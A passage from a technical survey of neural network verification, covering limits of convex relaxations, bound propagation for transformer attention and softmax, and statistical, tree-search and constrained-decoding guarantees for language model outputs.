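The true maximum is 1. The bound reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the ReLU's input and true output are both 0 but the triangle allows an output of 0.5. A person can find the exact range without relaxation because max never decreases when x or y grows, so its minimum and maximum on a box are its values at the lowest and highest corners.

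Rewriting the network doesn't help. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so somewhere on the diagonal x = y is a small square in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that, within this square, y + ReLU(x − y) can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bounds. The bounds for this replacement are inexact, so the bounds for the original network are too.

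However, the error can be tiny. For y + ReLU(x − y) on a square of side w, the upper bound is too high by w/2, and the proof guarantees only that some such square exists, which may be tiny. Max, like any continuous function, can also be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are within 0.001 of max's true range.

### The barrier for multi-neuron relaxations

Joint constraints, the idea behind kPoly and PRIMA, remove the error in the max example. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) relax the ReLU together with y, which passes through the same layer unchanged. Since x is at most 1, this yields ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1. kPoly would miss this constraint because it groups only unstable ReLUs, and this network has just one.

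Joint relaxations are not always exact either. Mao and colleagues consider the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately, which takes the convex hull of everything a whole layer can do. For any input set with more than one point and any number T, they construct a network whose bound from this relaxation is wrong by at least T. With one input x in [−1, 1] and T = 1, the network is

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1), u₂ = ReLU(x), f = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|,

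where each absolute value takes two more ReLUs. As x grows, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). On this bent path f is never below 1. But any convex set that contains both ends also contains their midpoint, (1, 0.5), where f is 0. Later layers cannot exclude the midpoint, because their constraints must allow every point that the earlier relaxation passes on. The lower bound is therefore at most 0.

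Increasing the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large, so its size alone means little. A second theorem is more informative because it shows that the computed range can also be arbitrarily many times wider than the true range.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the barrier, even if a relaxation can cover any fixed share of the layers below 100%. Adding enough layers that output their input unchanged between the two halves of the example prevents any group of jointly relaxed layers from reaching both halves. Only relaxing the entire network at once is always exact, and computing that relaxation is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. It also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks, and the group checked its proofs in Lean.

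Their barrier applies to relaxations made of linear constraints. A ReLU is defined exactly by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and the equation y(y − x) = 0, which linear constraints cannot express. *(DNN)^2* (2026) cites earlier work that captures this equation by writing ReLU verification as a completely positive program, a convex problem over matrices with no relaxation gap. Such programs are NP-hard to solve in general, so this reformulation does not remove the difficulty.

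### Restoring exactness

Changing the network can make the bounds exact. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of a network's output y, Mao and colleagues append the layers

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M),

which return y unchanged when it lies in [m, M] and clip it otherwise. Relaxing the two ReLUs jointly shows that their difference lies between 0 and M − m, so the final bounds are exactly m and M. In the example above, m is 1 and M is 3. As a verifier this is useless, since one has to know the answer first. Its purpose is to show that a suitable network exists for every continuous piecewise linear function.

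Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, but clipping gives exact bounds on one chosen input set, whereas the impossibility result is about exact bounds on every box. Even interval bounds are exact on one chosen set if the clipping is nested as M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(y − m)). The max example is better evidence for joint relaxations, because there a single network has exact bounds on every box.

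The other remedy is to split the input set into pieces. The relaxation is exact if every piece stays convex as it passes through the layers. In the example, splitting at x = 0 divides the bent path into two straight segments, and the relaxation then finds the true minimum of 1 on both.

Branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest layerwise relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs far fewer. For example, computing exact bounds on the maximum of 20 inputs, encoded as 19 nested comparisons, takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 cases with DeepPoly and one with joint constraints. The figure of 524,288 assumes that the verifier splits until no unstable ReLU is left. A competition verifier stops as soon as a bound proves the property, so joint constraints would usually save it fewer cases, and the time spent computing them would count against those savings.

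### What this means for certified accuracy

A robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, which can be far from exact. In the three-point dataset at radius 0.4, interval analysis proves that the output of 1 − |x| is at least 0.2 around the middle point. The true minimum is 0.6, but 0.2 is enough to prove robustness. The barrier theorems also assume that the verifier never splits the problem into cases, but all the leading tools do.

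Measurements support this, since inexact bounds at test time account for very little of the gap at 8/255. Most of the gap arises in training, where the theorems are less informative. Showing that the gap is permanent would require a proof that every provable network with high accuracy on natural images is impractically large, or that no feasible training method can find one, and none of these papers proves either.

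Work on single-neuron relaxations and work on joint ones both suggest training with joint constraints, because more functions then have networks with exact bounds. So far, researchers in certified training have used joint constraints only to verify networks after training. Training with them would require recomputing the constraints at every step, and might run into the same optimization problems as training with DeepPoly. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

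## How far has bound propagation got with transformers?

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also multiply uncertain values by each other, which verifiers handle much less well. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

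### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or image patches) and turns each into a vector called an embedding. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Verifiers already have rules for bounding most of the feed-forward part.

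In the attention step, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i compares its query with the key of every token j, converts the resulting scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ e^(sᵢₗ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a query. A transformer layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its d is 64, so each score is a sum of 64 products of two uncertain numbers. The last line also multiplies uncertain numbers, since both the weights and the values can change.

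Softmax makes each attention weight depend on all of a token's scores, because the weights always add up to 1. If there are two scores and each ranges over [−1, 1], each weight can be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88. When the two values being weighted are both 1, the output is exactly 1, but a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

Attention also spreads uncertainty quickly. In a convolutional network, a changed pixel at first affects only nearby units, and GPUPoly used this locality to save memory. After just one transformer layer, a changed word can affect the vector of every token that attends to it.

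### The product of two intervals

Let q = 2 + x and k = 2 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Both factors range over [1, 3], so interval arithmetic gives [1, 9] for their product. The true product is 4 − x², which ranges only over [3, 4].

In 2020 Shi and colleagues extended CROWN-style linear bounds to transformers. If q lies in [l_q, u_q] and k in [l_k, u_k], then (q − l_q)(u_k − k) is never negative. Multiplying this out gives an upper bound on the product that is linear in q and k, and a similar step gives a lower bound:

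qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k

qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k

In the example, the upper bound is 3q + k − 3 = 5 + 2x, which is at most 7. The lower bound is q + k − 1 = 3. The range [3, 7] is half as wide as the one from intervals, but still four times as wide as the true range.

The upper bound exceeds the true product by (q − l_q)(u_k − k), which can be as large as the product of the two intervals' widths. For a ReLU, DeepPoly's upper line is too high by at most a quarter of the width of the input interval. If all intervals double in width, the largest possible error doubles for a ReLU and quadruples for a product.

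Shi's group tested the method on sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, which label reviews as positive or negative. They let the embeddings of one or two words vary within a ball and searched for the largest radius at which the label provably stayed the same.

### DeepT: zonotopes for attention

The SRI Lab's method for transformers, DeepT, appeared in 2021. Bonaert and colleagues based it on the multi-norm zonotope, which describes each variable by

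x = c + Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼεⱼ.

The εⱼ are the usual noise symbols. The φᵢ are new and share a single limit, for instance that their squares add up to at most 1. The φᵢ can describe a Euclidean ball around a word's embedding exactly. An ordinary zonotope has to start from a larger shape such as a box, and with 128 entries per embedding, the box's corners are about 11 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

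To multiply two variables, DeepT multiplies out their expressions. It keeps the constant and linear terms unchanged and bounds the products of noise symbols. With x = ε₁, the example becomes (2 + ε₁)(2 − ε₁) = 4 − ε₁². DeepT's fast rule allows the quadratic term to have either sign, which gives [3, 5]. A slower, more precise rule uses the fact that a square is never negative, which gives the true range, [3, 4].

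For softmax, DeepT rewrites each weight as 1 / Σₗ e^(sₗ − sᵢ). It subtracts the scores before applying the exponential, so noise symbols that two scores share can cancel. It then tightens the result with the condition that the weights add up to 1.

These steps keep adding noise symbols, which fill up memory. Suppose we want to verify GPT-2 small on 100 tokens, all of them perturbed. Each token's vector has 768 entries, so the input needs 76,800 symbols. Storing a coefficient for every symbol in every entry takes 5.9 billion numbers, or about 24 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Each head of the first layer computes 5,050 scores, because a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Adding one symbol per score raises the total to about 42 gigabytes, before softmax and the feed-forward network add theirs. DeepT therefore keeps only the most important symbols between layers and merges the rest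 into one new symbol per variable. The result remains sound but loses some of the dependence between variables.

Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to verify sentiment classifiers with up to 12 layers, and reported average certified radii up to 28 times larger than those of the earlier linear bounds. They also proved robustness to attacks that can replace every word of a sentence with a synonym. If each word has eight synonyms, a ten-word sentence has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, variants. DeepT encloses all of them in one region. In the lab's tests, checking the variants one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

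### Tighter bounds for the product

A second upper bound, symmetric to the one from 2020, follows from (u_q − q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0. In the example it is 5 − 2x. The smaller of the two bounds is 5 − 2|x|, which never exceeds 5 but is not linear. A verifier that kept both planes for every product would have to handle exponentially many combinations.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, turn this into a problem that verifiers already know. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). Replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope λ gives the upper bound

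(1 − λ)A + λB,

which is linear and sound for every λ between 0 and 1. The bound from 2020 is the case λ = 0, and its mirror image is λ = 1. One version of their verifier, BuFFeT, picks a plane by a simple rule based on the range of the ReLU's input, much as DeepPoly does. The other, o-BuFFeT, searches for good values with an optimizer, as α-CROWN does. In the example, the two planes give an upper bound of 7 on their own, while λ = 0.5 makes x cancel and gives 5.

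The group tested BuFFeT on ten models, including the compressed language model TinyBERT, with 140 sentiment-analysis tasks per model. BuFFeT was more precise than the 2020 method on most tasks but took longer. Since the 2020 method was the baseline, the results don't show whether BuFFeT also improves on DeepT. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents another verifier based on abstract interpretation.

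Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the product is also the source of the computational difficulty. Finding the exact worst case for one attention head over boxes is NP-hard if the query can vary, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, each score is linear in the key, and the worst case can be computed in polynomial time despite the softmax.

Ataei's own bound relaxes the scores, softmax and values of a head together. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, while the range of the output shrinks only in proportion to the radius. Methods that bound one operation at a time don't account for how the operations vary together. For example, if two operations contribute x² and −x² to a sum, with x in [−1, 1], the sum is always 0, but adding their separate upper bounds of 1 and 0 gives an upper bound of 1.

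On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate covers one head and one direction of its output, with the perturbation applied directly to the head's input vectors. A proof about the model's final output would also have to track the perturbation through the other layers.

### An exact bound for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax. Its method solves one part of the problem exactly. Given an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each token, it finds the smallest possible weighted average of the coefficients.

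The minimum always occurs where every score is at one end of its interval. With K tokens there are 2ᴷ such combinations, but only K + 1 need checking. The method sorts the tokens by coefficient, gives those with the smallest coefficients their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every place to divide the two groups.

Take three tokens with coefficients 1, 2 and 6, and let each exponential e^(sⱼ) range over [1, 2].

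| Tokens with the highest score | Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| First | 2, 1, 1 | 2.5 |
| First and second | 2, 2, 1 | 2.4 |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |

The exact minimum is 2.4. Bounding each weight separately shows only that each is at least 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0.2 · (1 + 2 + 6) = 1.8. No sound method that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients can prove a lower bound above 2.4.

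Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this step into a CROWN-style verifier, Vertex-CROWN, and tested it on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. At a radius of 0.03, it raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% with 16 tokens per image, and from 46.5% to 92.5% with 49 tokens. On selected small attention models, it took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per test, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and several minutes for branch and bound.

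These gains show that verifiers had been missing many proofs because their softmax bounds were loose. This is consistent with Ataei's result, because a fast algorithm could remove the error from softmax, whereas no fast exact algorithm exists for the varying product unless P = NP. Even with an exact softmax step, loose score intervals still lead to loose bounds. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified only 1.2% of the images, up from 0.1% with CROWN.

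### Long contexts in recurrent models

The number of scores in an attention head grows with the square of the context length. Recurrent models such as Mamba avoid this by reading one token at a time and storing what they have read in a fixed-size state. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines whether intervals can bound this state however long the context is.

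In Mamba, each entry of the state changes by

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how fast the model forgets, and uₜ is the new information. If aₜ is fixed at 0.9 and every uₜ is uncertain by 0.01 in either direction, the uncertainty in the state approaches 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 and never exceeds it. For real models aₜ depends on the input too, but a similar formula still gives a limit. Given the intervals for aₜ and uₜ, the recurrence adds no further looseness.

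Interval boxes fail when the update rotates the state. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state entries in which each step shortens the state vector by 15%, yet the box around it grows by a factor of 1.2. If each input is uncertain by δ, the true state stays within 4.7δ of zero, but after 50 steps the box extends more than 22,000δ along each axis. Using discs instead of boxes avoids this growth. In the older LSTM and GRU models, whose gates depend on the previous state, boxes became useless after a few dozen tokens.

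For Mamba-like models, the method can certify an answer about a document preceded by any number of copies of a perturbed passage, and the computation required doesn't depend on the number of copies. It can also cover every context made from a given set of tokens, but in the tests this was informative mainly when the set had a single token. When the training loss included this certificate, small models based on minGRU, a simplified GRU, certified nearly as many documents with repeated passages as without them and kept a standard accuracy above 80%. Mamba's standard accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

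### From small vision transformers to GPT-2

The competition's vision-transformer benchmark shows what general verifiers can do with a complete transformer. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two and three layers, standard accuracies of 59.8% and 62.2%, and three heads per layer. The designers deliberately made the networks small and replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear function after training. They also removed most images that an attack could cause to be misclassified or that simple CROWN-like bounds could verify. With 100 seconds per image and a radius of 1/255, Vibecheck proved 111 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

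*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to the whole of GPT-2 small, aiming to prove that the model's preferred next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. Computing the derivatives of the scores for all 50,257 tokens would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for a smaller group of scores. For embedding changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of the 50 text samples.

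This result is weaker than a proof by a sound verifier. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor of 2, which removed the false certificates found in testing. With a factor of 1.5, the certified share would have been 54%. Tests on 150 samples at three radii found no further errors, but they cannot show that a factor of 2 is always enough.

| Model | Parameters | What the certificate covers | Result |
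|---|---|---|---|
| Competition vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Whole classifier, radius 1/255 | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 |
| GPT-2 small, Ataei | 124 million in the full model | One head at a time | Bounds typically 4–20 times tighter than CROWN's |
| GPT-2 small, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 124 million | Next token, radius 0.002 | 40% certified, with a tested safety factor |

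*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using the verifier CORA. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, who work on NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, which aims to develop an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models.

### Memory and time

A domain for large models has to limit memory use, as the calculation for GPT-2 small shows. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encountered this problem with a camera-based emergency braking system. Verifying such a system requires a network that generates the possible camera images. When the image generator used attention, the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a data-centre GPU.

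The same work measured how attention affects running time. It divided the system's possible states into 10,000 cells and compared three versions of the network that interprets the image, with the same computing budget for each. The verifier proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional version, 55 with an attention version of similar size (112,000 parameters), and 10 with a larger attention version with 1.73 million parameters.

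### Looseness and context length

More computing power would not help where the bounds are too loose. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi varied the number of tokens in artificial attention problems at a radius of 0.02. The table shows the average margin Vertex-Softmax proved and the average smallest margin an attack found. The attack margins are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

| Tokens | Certified | Proved margin | Margin under attack | Gap |
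|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 128 | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The certified share drops to zero only partly because the bounds get looser. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the margin under attack falls by 0.24, while the gap between it and the proved margin widens by about 0.09, so about three quarters of the decline in the proved margin comes from problems that are less robust. A more basic difficulty is that the gap is nearly twice the margin under attack even with four tokens. Longer sequences are also not always harder to certify, as the digit models with 49 tokens did better than those with 16.

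The effect of depth is harder to measure, because the deeper models in these experiments usually differ in other ways too. The competition's two vision transformers, for example, also differ in patch size and training. The product rule suggests that errors build up quickly. If one layer's bounds are twice as wide as they should be, the largest possible error in the next layer's products quadruples.

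### How small the provable changes are

The certified share also falls steeply as the radius grows. On zeros and ones with 16 tokens, Vertex-CROWN certified 91.6% of images at a radius of 0.02 and 26.0% at 0.05. With all ten digits, it certified 12.9% at 0.02. A convolutional network trained with AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 94% on the same ten digits at a radius of 0.3, which is 15 times as large.

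That comparison exaggerates the effect of attention, because AD-CERT trains a network specifically for verification. Transformers have had much less of this training. One of the competition's vision transformers was trained without an interval loss, and the other with an interval loss weighted at only 0.01. Stronger certified training might allow larger radii, though it would probably lower accuracy, as it does for convolutional networks.

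For text, a small radius has another drawback. A certificate for a ball around a word's embedding covers replacing the word only if the ball contains another word's embedding. For example, Xie and Alanwar test synonyms by drawing a box around a word and up to eight of its synonyms, then shrinking the box towards the original word by a factor between 0 and 1. The box is certain to contain the synonyms only at a factor of 1, so a certificate at a smaller factor may not cover any real substitution.

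## What can be guaranteed about a language model without bounding the whole network?

Because proofs about whole transformers cover only small changes to the input, researchers have also looked for guarantees that don't require bounds on every layer. They verify a small network attached to the language model, estimate how often the model's answers are acceptable, search its most likely outputs, or restrict what it can write. Each approach requires stating precisely what to guarantee, which for language can be harder than proving it.

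### Writing down the property

Local robustness is a sensible requirement for an image classifier because changing every pixel by 2/255 almost never changes what a picture shows. In text, the size of an edit is not a reliable guide to whether the answer should change. If a user asks whether painkillers are safe with a glass of wine, replacing "wine" with "water" changes the right answer. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" have almost no words in common but require the same disclosure.

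Acceptable output is also hard to specify. A chatbot can answer a question well in many ways, so a specification shouldn't require one fixed answer, and no formula defines "harmless" or "truthful". Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that every evaluation therefore uses a program, such as a toxicity classifier, to accept or reject responses. A proof can then show that responses pass the classifier, but the classifier may be wrong about them.

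Images only partly avoid this problem. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so researchers verify small regions around known examples instead. They also criticise the competition's specification format, VNN-LIB, for allowing only one network per property. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this restriction. Users can now express more properties but still have to decide what "harmless" means.

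Verifying a language model's outputs requires a rule for telling good outputs from bad ones, however fast the verifier is. A faster verifier would still help, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10⁷⁵ possible outputs of just 16 tokens. The safeNLP benchmark is a case where speed is no longer the obstacle.

### Verifying a classifier on top of embeddings

safeNLP contains two classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the benchmark represents it with 30 numbers. The classifier that reads them has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs.

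To build an input region, the designers create variants of a sentence by changing characters or words, or by having the language model Vicuna paraphrase it. They embed all the versions and enclose the resulting vectors in a box. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns the correct class to every point in the box. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds per instance, proving 418 and refuting 662.

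Neither verdict applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a vector in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the box, but the box may contain few sentences beyond those used to build it, or some that belong to the other class. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. In one example, Vicuna rewords a question about whether the chatbot is human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If the box includes this sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

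Making the regions smaller does not solve the problem, because a small cube around a sentence misses most rewordings of it. Casadio's group tried cubes around single sentences first. On the medical data, ERAN verified 99.6% of cubes with a radius of 0.005 but only 8.7% with a radius of 0.05, each on a network trained for that size. The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain so little. Boxes built from actual rewordings did better on both verification and coverage of rewordings.

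Better verifiers also proved more on the same medical network and regions. ERAN verified 57.4%, Marabou 82.2% and α,β-CROWN 88.4%. However, using a better verifier doesn't change the regions, so any sentences wrongly included in them remain.

Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. If a filter detects the question "Are you a robot?", ordinary code can return a fixed, truthful reply. If the question goes to a chatbot instead, the proof does not cover the chatbot's answer. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT either, so unusual wording can still produce an embedding outside every verified region.

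### Statistical certificates over prompts

Gagandeep Singh, who helped develop DeepPoly, now leads a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that works on guarantees for whole language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) describes the group's statistical approach, which treats the model as a black box. The user defines a probability distribution over prompts and a test that accepts or rejects each response. The certificate bounds the probability that the model's response to a prompt drawn from this distribution passes the test.

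1. Draw N prompts independently from the distribution.
2. Run the model on each and count the k responses that pass.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for p. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the value of p at which k or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would.

If all N responses pass, the lower end is 0.025^(1/N). For 300 prompts this is 98.8%, so a failure rate of up to 1.2% is still possible. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million prompts without a failure.

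Lumos is a programming language for defining the prompt distributions. It represents scenarios as graphs, with edges joining related questions or concepts, and builds prompts from randomly chosen parts of a graph. For instance, a program can test a multi-turn conversation by following a random path through related harmful questions and checking every reply. Chaudhary's group also used Lumos to generate driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text. They found with high confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe for right turns in the rain.

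The certificate applies to the distribution as a whole, not to any particular prompt. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random, so a model that passes on 99.9% of them can still fail on the one the attacker chooses. The result also depends on what the designer includes in the distribution, since leaving out a common kind of request can make a model look safer than it is in use.

Such guarantees weaken further over long conversations if a separate bound for each turn is multiplied together. If each reply has a guaranteed 99% chance of being safe, the bound for 50 turns is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping conversation states into modes and bounding the transitions between them.

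Chaudhary and colleagues argue that black-box statistics give the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed systems, because verifiers that analyse the network's weights don't scale and companies keep their best models' weights private. Privacy isn't an obstacle for a developer checking its own model. A developer with access to the probability of each next token can prove something about a single prompt without sampling.

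### Searching the tree of likely outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Model checking, a standard method for verifying systems with many states, can compute how likely such a process is to reach a bad state, but the full tree is far too large to check.

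In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the likely branches of the tree of possible outputs. At each step, their tool LLMCHECKER adds tokens in descending order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold α or their number reaches a maximum k. It merges all other tokens into one end state and passes the tree to the model checker Storm. To test for copied text, they prompted two models with the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, using α = 0.9 and k = 5. The probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

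These figures are exact for the reduced tree but not for the model. If each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, five steps keep 0.9⁵, or 59%, and less where the five-token limit applies first. The missing branches may contain more copied text, so 0.33 is only a lower bound, and a result of zero would not show that the model never copies. Even the reduced trees can be large. A gender-bias test on five tokens from Mistral-7B produced 260,351 states and took more than 13 hours, although it kept as little as 80% of the probability at each step.

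BEAVER, also from Singh's group, accounts for unexplored branches by computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable response. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.55 and unacceptable ones with 0.15. The remaining 0.30 is unresolved, so the true probability lies between 0.55 and 0.85. BEAVER then extends the most probable unfinished branch and updates both bounds. This is a form of branch and bound, and the bounds are valid whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every branch above a given probability.

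A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 90%, as safe if it is provably at least 90%, and as open otherwise. The table shows the results for 300 adversarial prompts per task, with responses of up to 32 tokens.

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
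| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It proved 279 toxicity prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B, while a baseline that sampled whole responses and added up their exact probabilities proved only 34. The baseline learns nothing new when it samples the same response again, whereas BEAVER never examines a branch twice.

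Wadhwa's group combined the two kinds of guarantee by running BEAVER on randomly drawn prompts, which gives a statistical bound on the share of prompts that are risky. On a privacy task, they counted a prompt as risky if the model reveals a leaked email address with a probability above 10%. They showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all tasks, but the lowest bounds in its results are 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity.

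These guarantees cover short outputs, because the number of branches grows quickly with length. The bounds also apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities, which other sampling settings change. In two models that write out their reasoning before answering, 22% and 49% of the reasoning chains that contained secure draft code led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky, so a check on the reasoning alone would have missed these cases.

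### Constraining what the model can write

A program can prevent a language model from producing invalid outputs instead of checking for them afterwards. In constrained decoding, the program examines the text so far before each step and sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, so the model can only produce allowed tokens. The guarantee holds for any network because it comes from the program, not the weights.

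The SRI Lab's LMQL, published in 2023, made this available as a query language. A user writes a prompt with gaps for the model to fill and adds conditions on each gap, such as a maximum length or a list of permitted answers. If the answer has to be "yes" or "no", LMQL blocks every token that cannot begin or continue one of those words. The reply is guaranteed to have the right form, but it may be wrong.

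Program code needs more complicated rules. Suppose s is a piece of text in a TypeScript program, and the model has written `let n: number = s`, which declares n as a number. Ending the line here would cause a type error, but continuing with `.length` would make it valid. The decoder therefore must check whether any continuation would give a value of the right type. In 2025 the SRI Lab and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built such a decoder for a large part of TypeScript. It cut compilation errors by more than half, while rules for syntax alone would have prevented fewer than one in ten. Some errors remain because a model can reach its length limit before finishing the program.

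Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing or contain a security hole. For instance, it can copy too much data into a fixed block of memory without violating any type rule. Constraints can also steer a model towards unlikely answers. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and its next token is valid 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Among its valid outputs, those starting with B are ten times as common as those starting with A. But a decoder that only blocks invalid tokens still starts with A 90% of the time, and then forces a continuation to which the model gave a very low probability.

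Wadhwa and colleagues add that external restrictions don't protect a model once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run it without the restrictions. This matters for safety rules, which some users want to avoid, but much less for code generation, where the constraint helps the user.

### Proving a finding about one part of the network

Some researchers do look inside the model but prove something narrower than the robustness of its final output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what individual parts of a network do, usually by observing them on particular inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses zonotope-like shapes to test whether such an observation also holds for every embedding in a small ball around the input.

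One of its tests concerns two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, numbered 0.1 and 0.10. Earlier work had assigned both the same role, which is to attend from the second appearance of a name in a sentence to the first. To prove that a head keeps attending most to the same token, the method bounds every other token's score minus that token's score. If all these differences stay negative throughout the ball, the top token cannot change, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. The method keeps products of queries and keys as quadratic expressions. For example, if a difference is −1 + 0.3t + 0.5t² with t in [−1, 1], it is at most −0.2, so the other token's score always stays lower.

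On 60 prompts with a repeated name, the method certified head 0.10 on all 60 at a radius of 0.0005, but head 0.1 on only one. The heads already differed on the unperturbed prompts, where head 0.10 showed the expected behaviour on all 60 and head 0.1 on 36, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it describes the difference as invisible when one looks at single inputs. The proofs still add information about how stable each head is. Loose bounds probably explain little of the difference in certification, because across the first layer at radius 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% that attacks failed to change.

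In the second layer, the two figures were 47.9% and 78.1%. Only the first-layer certificates avoid the estimated error term that the method's next-token results depend on. Even these certificates have little bearing on actual changes of wording, because a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of another token. At 0.002, the method could no longer certify head 0.10 on any prompt.

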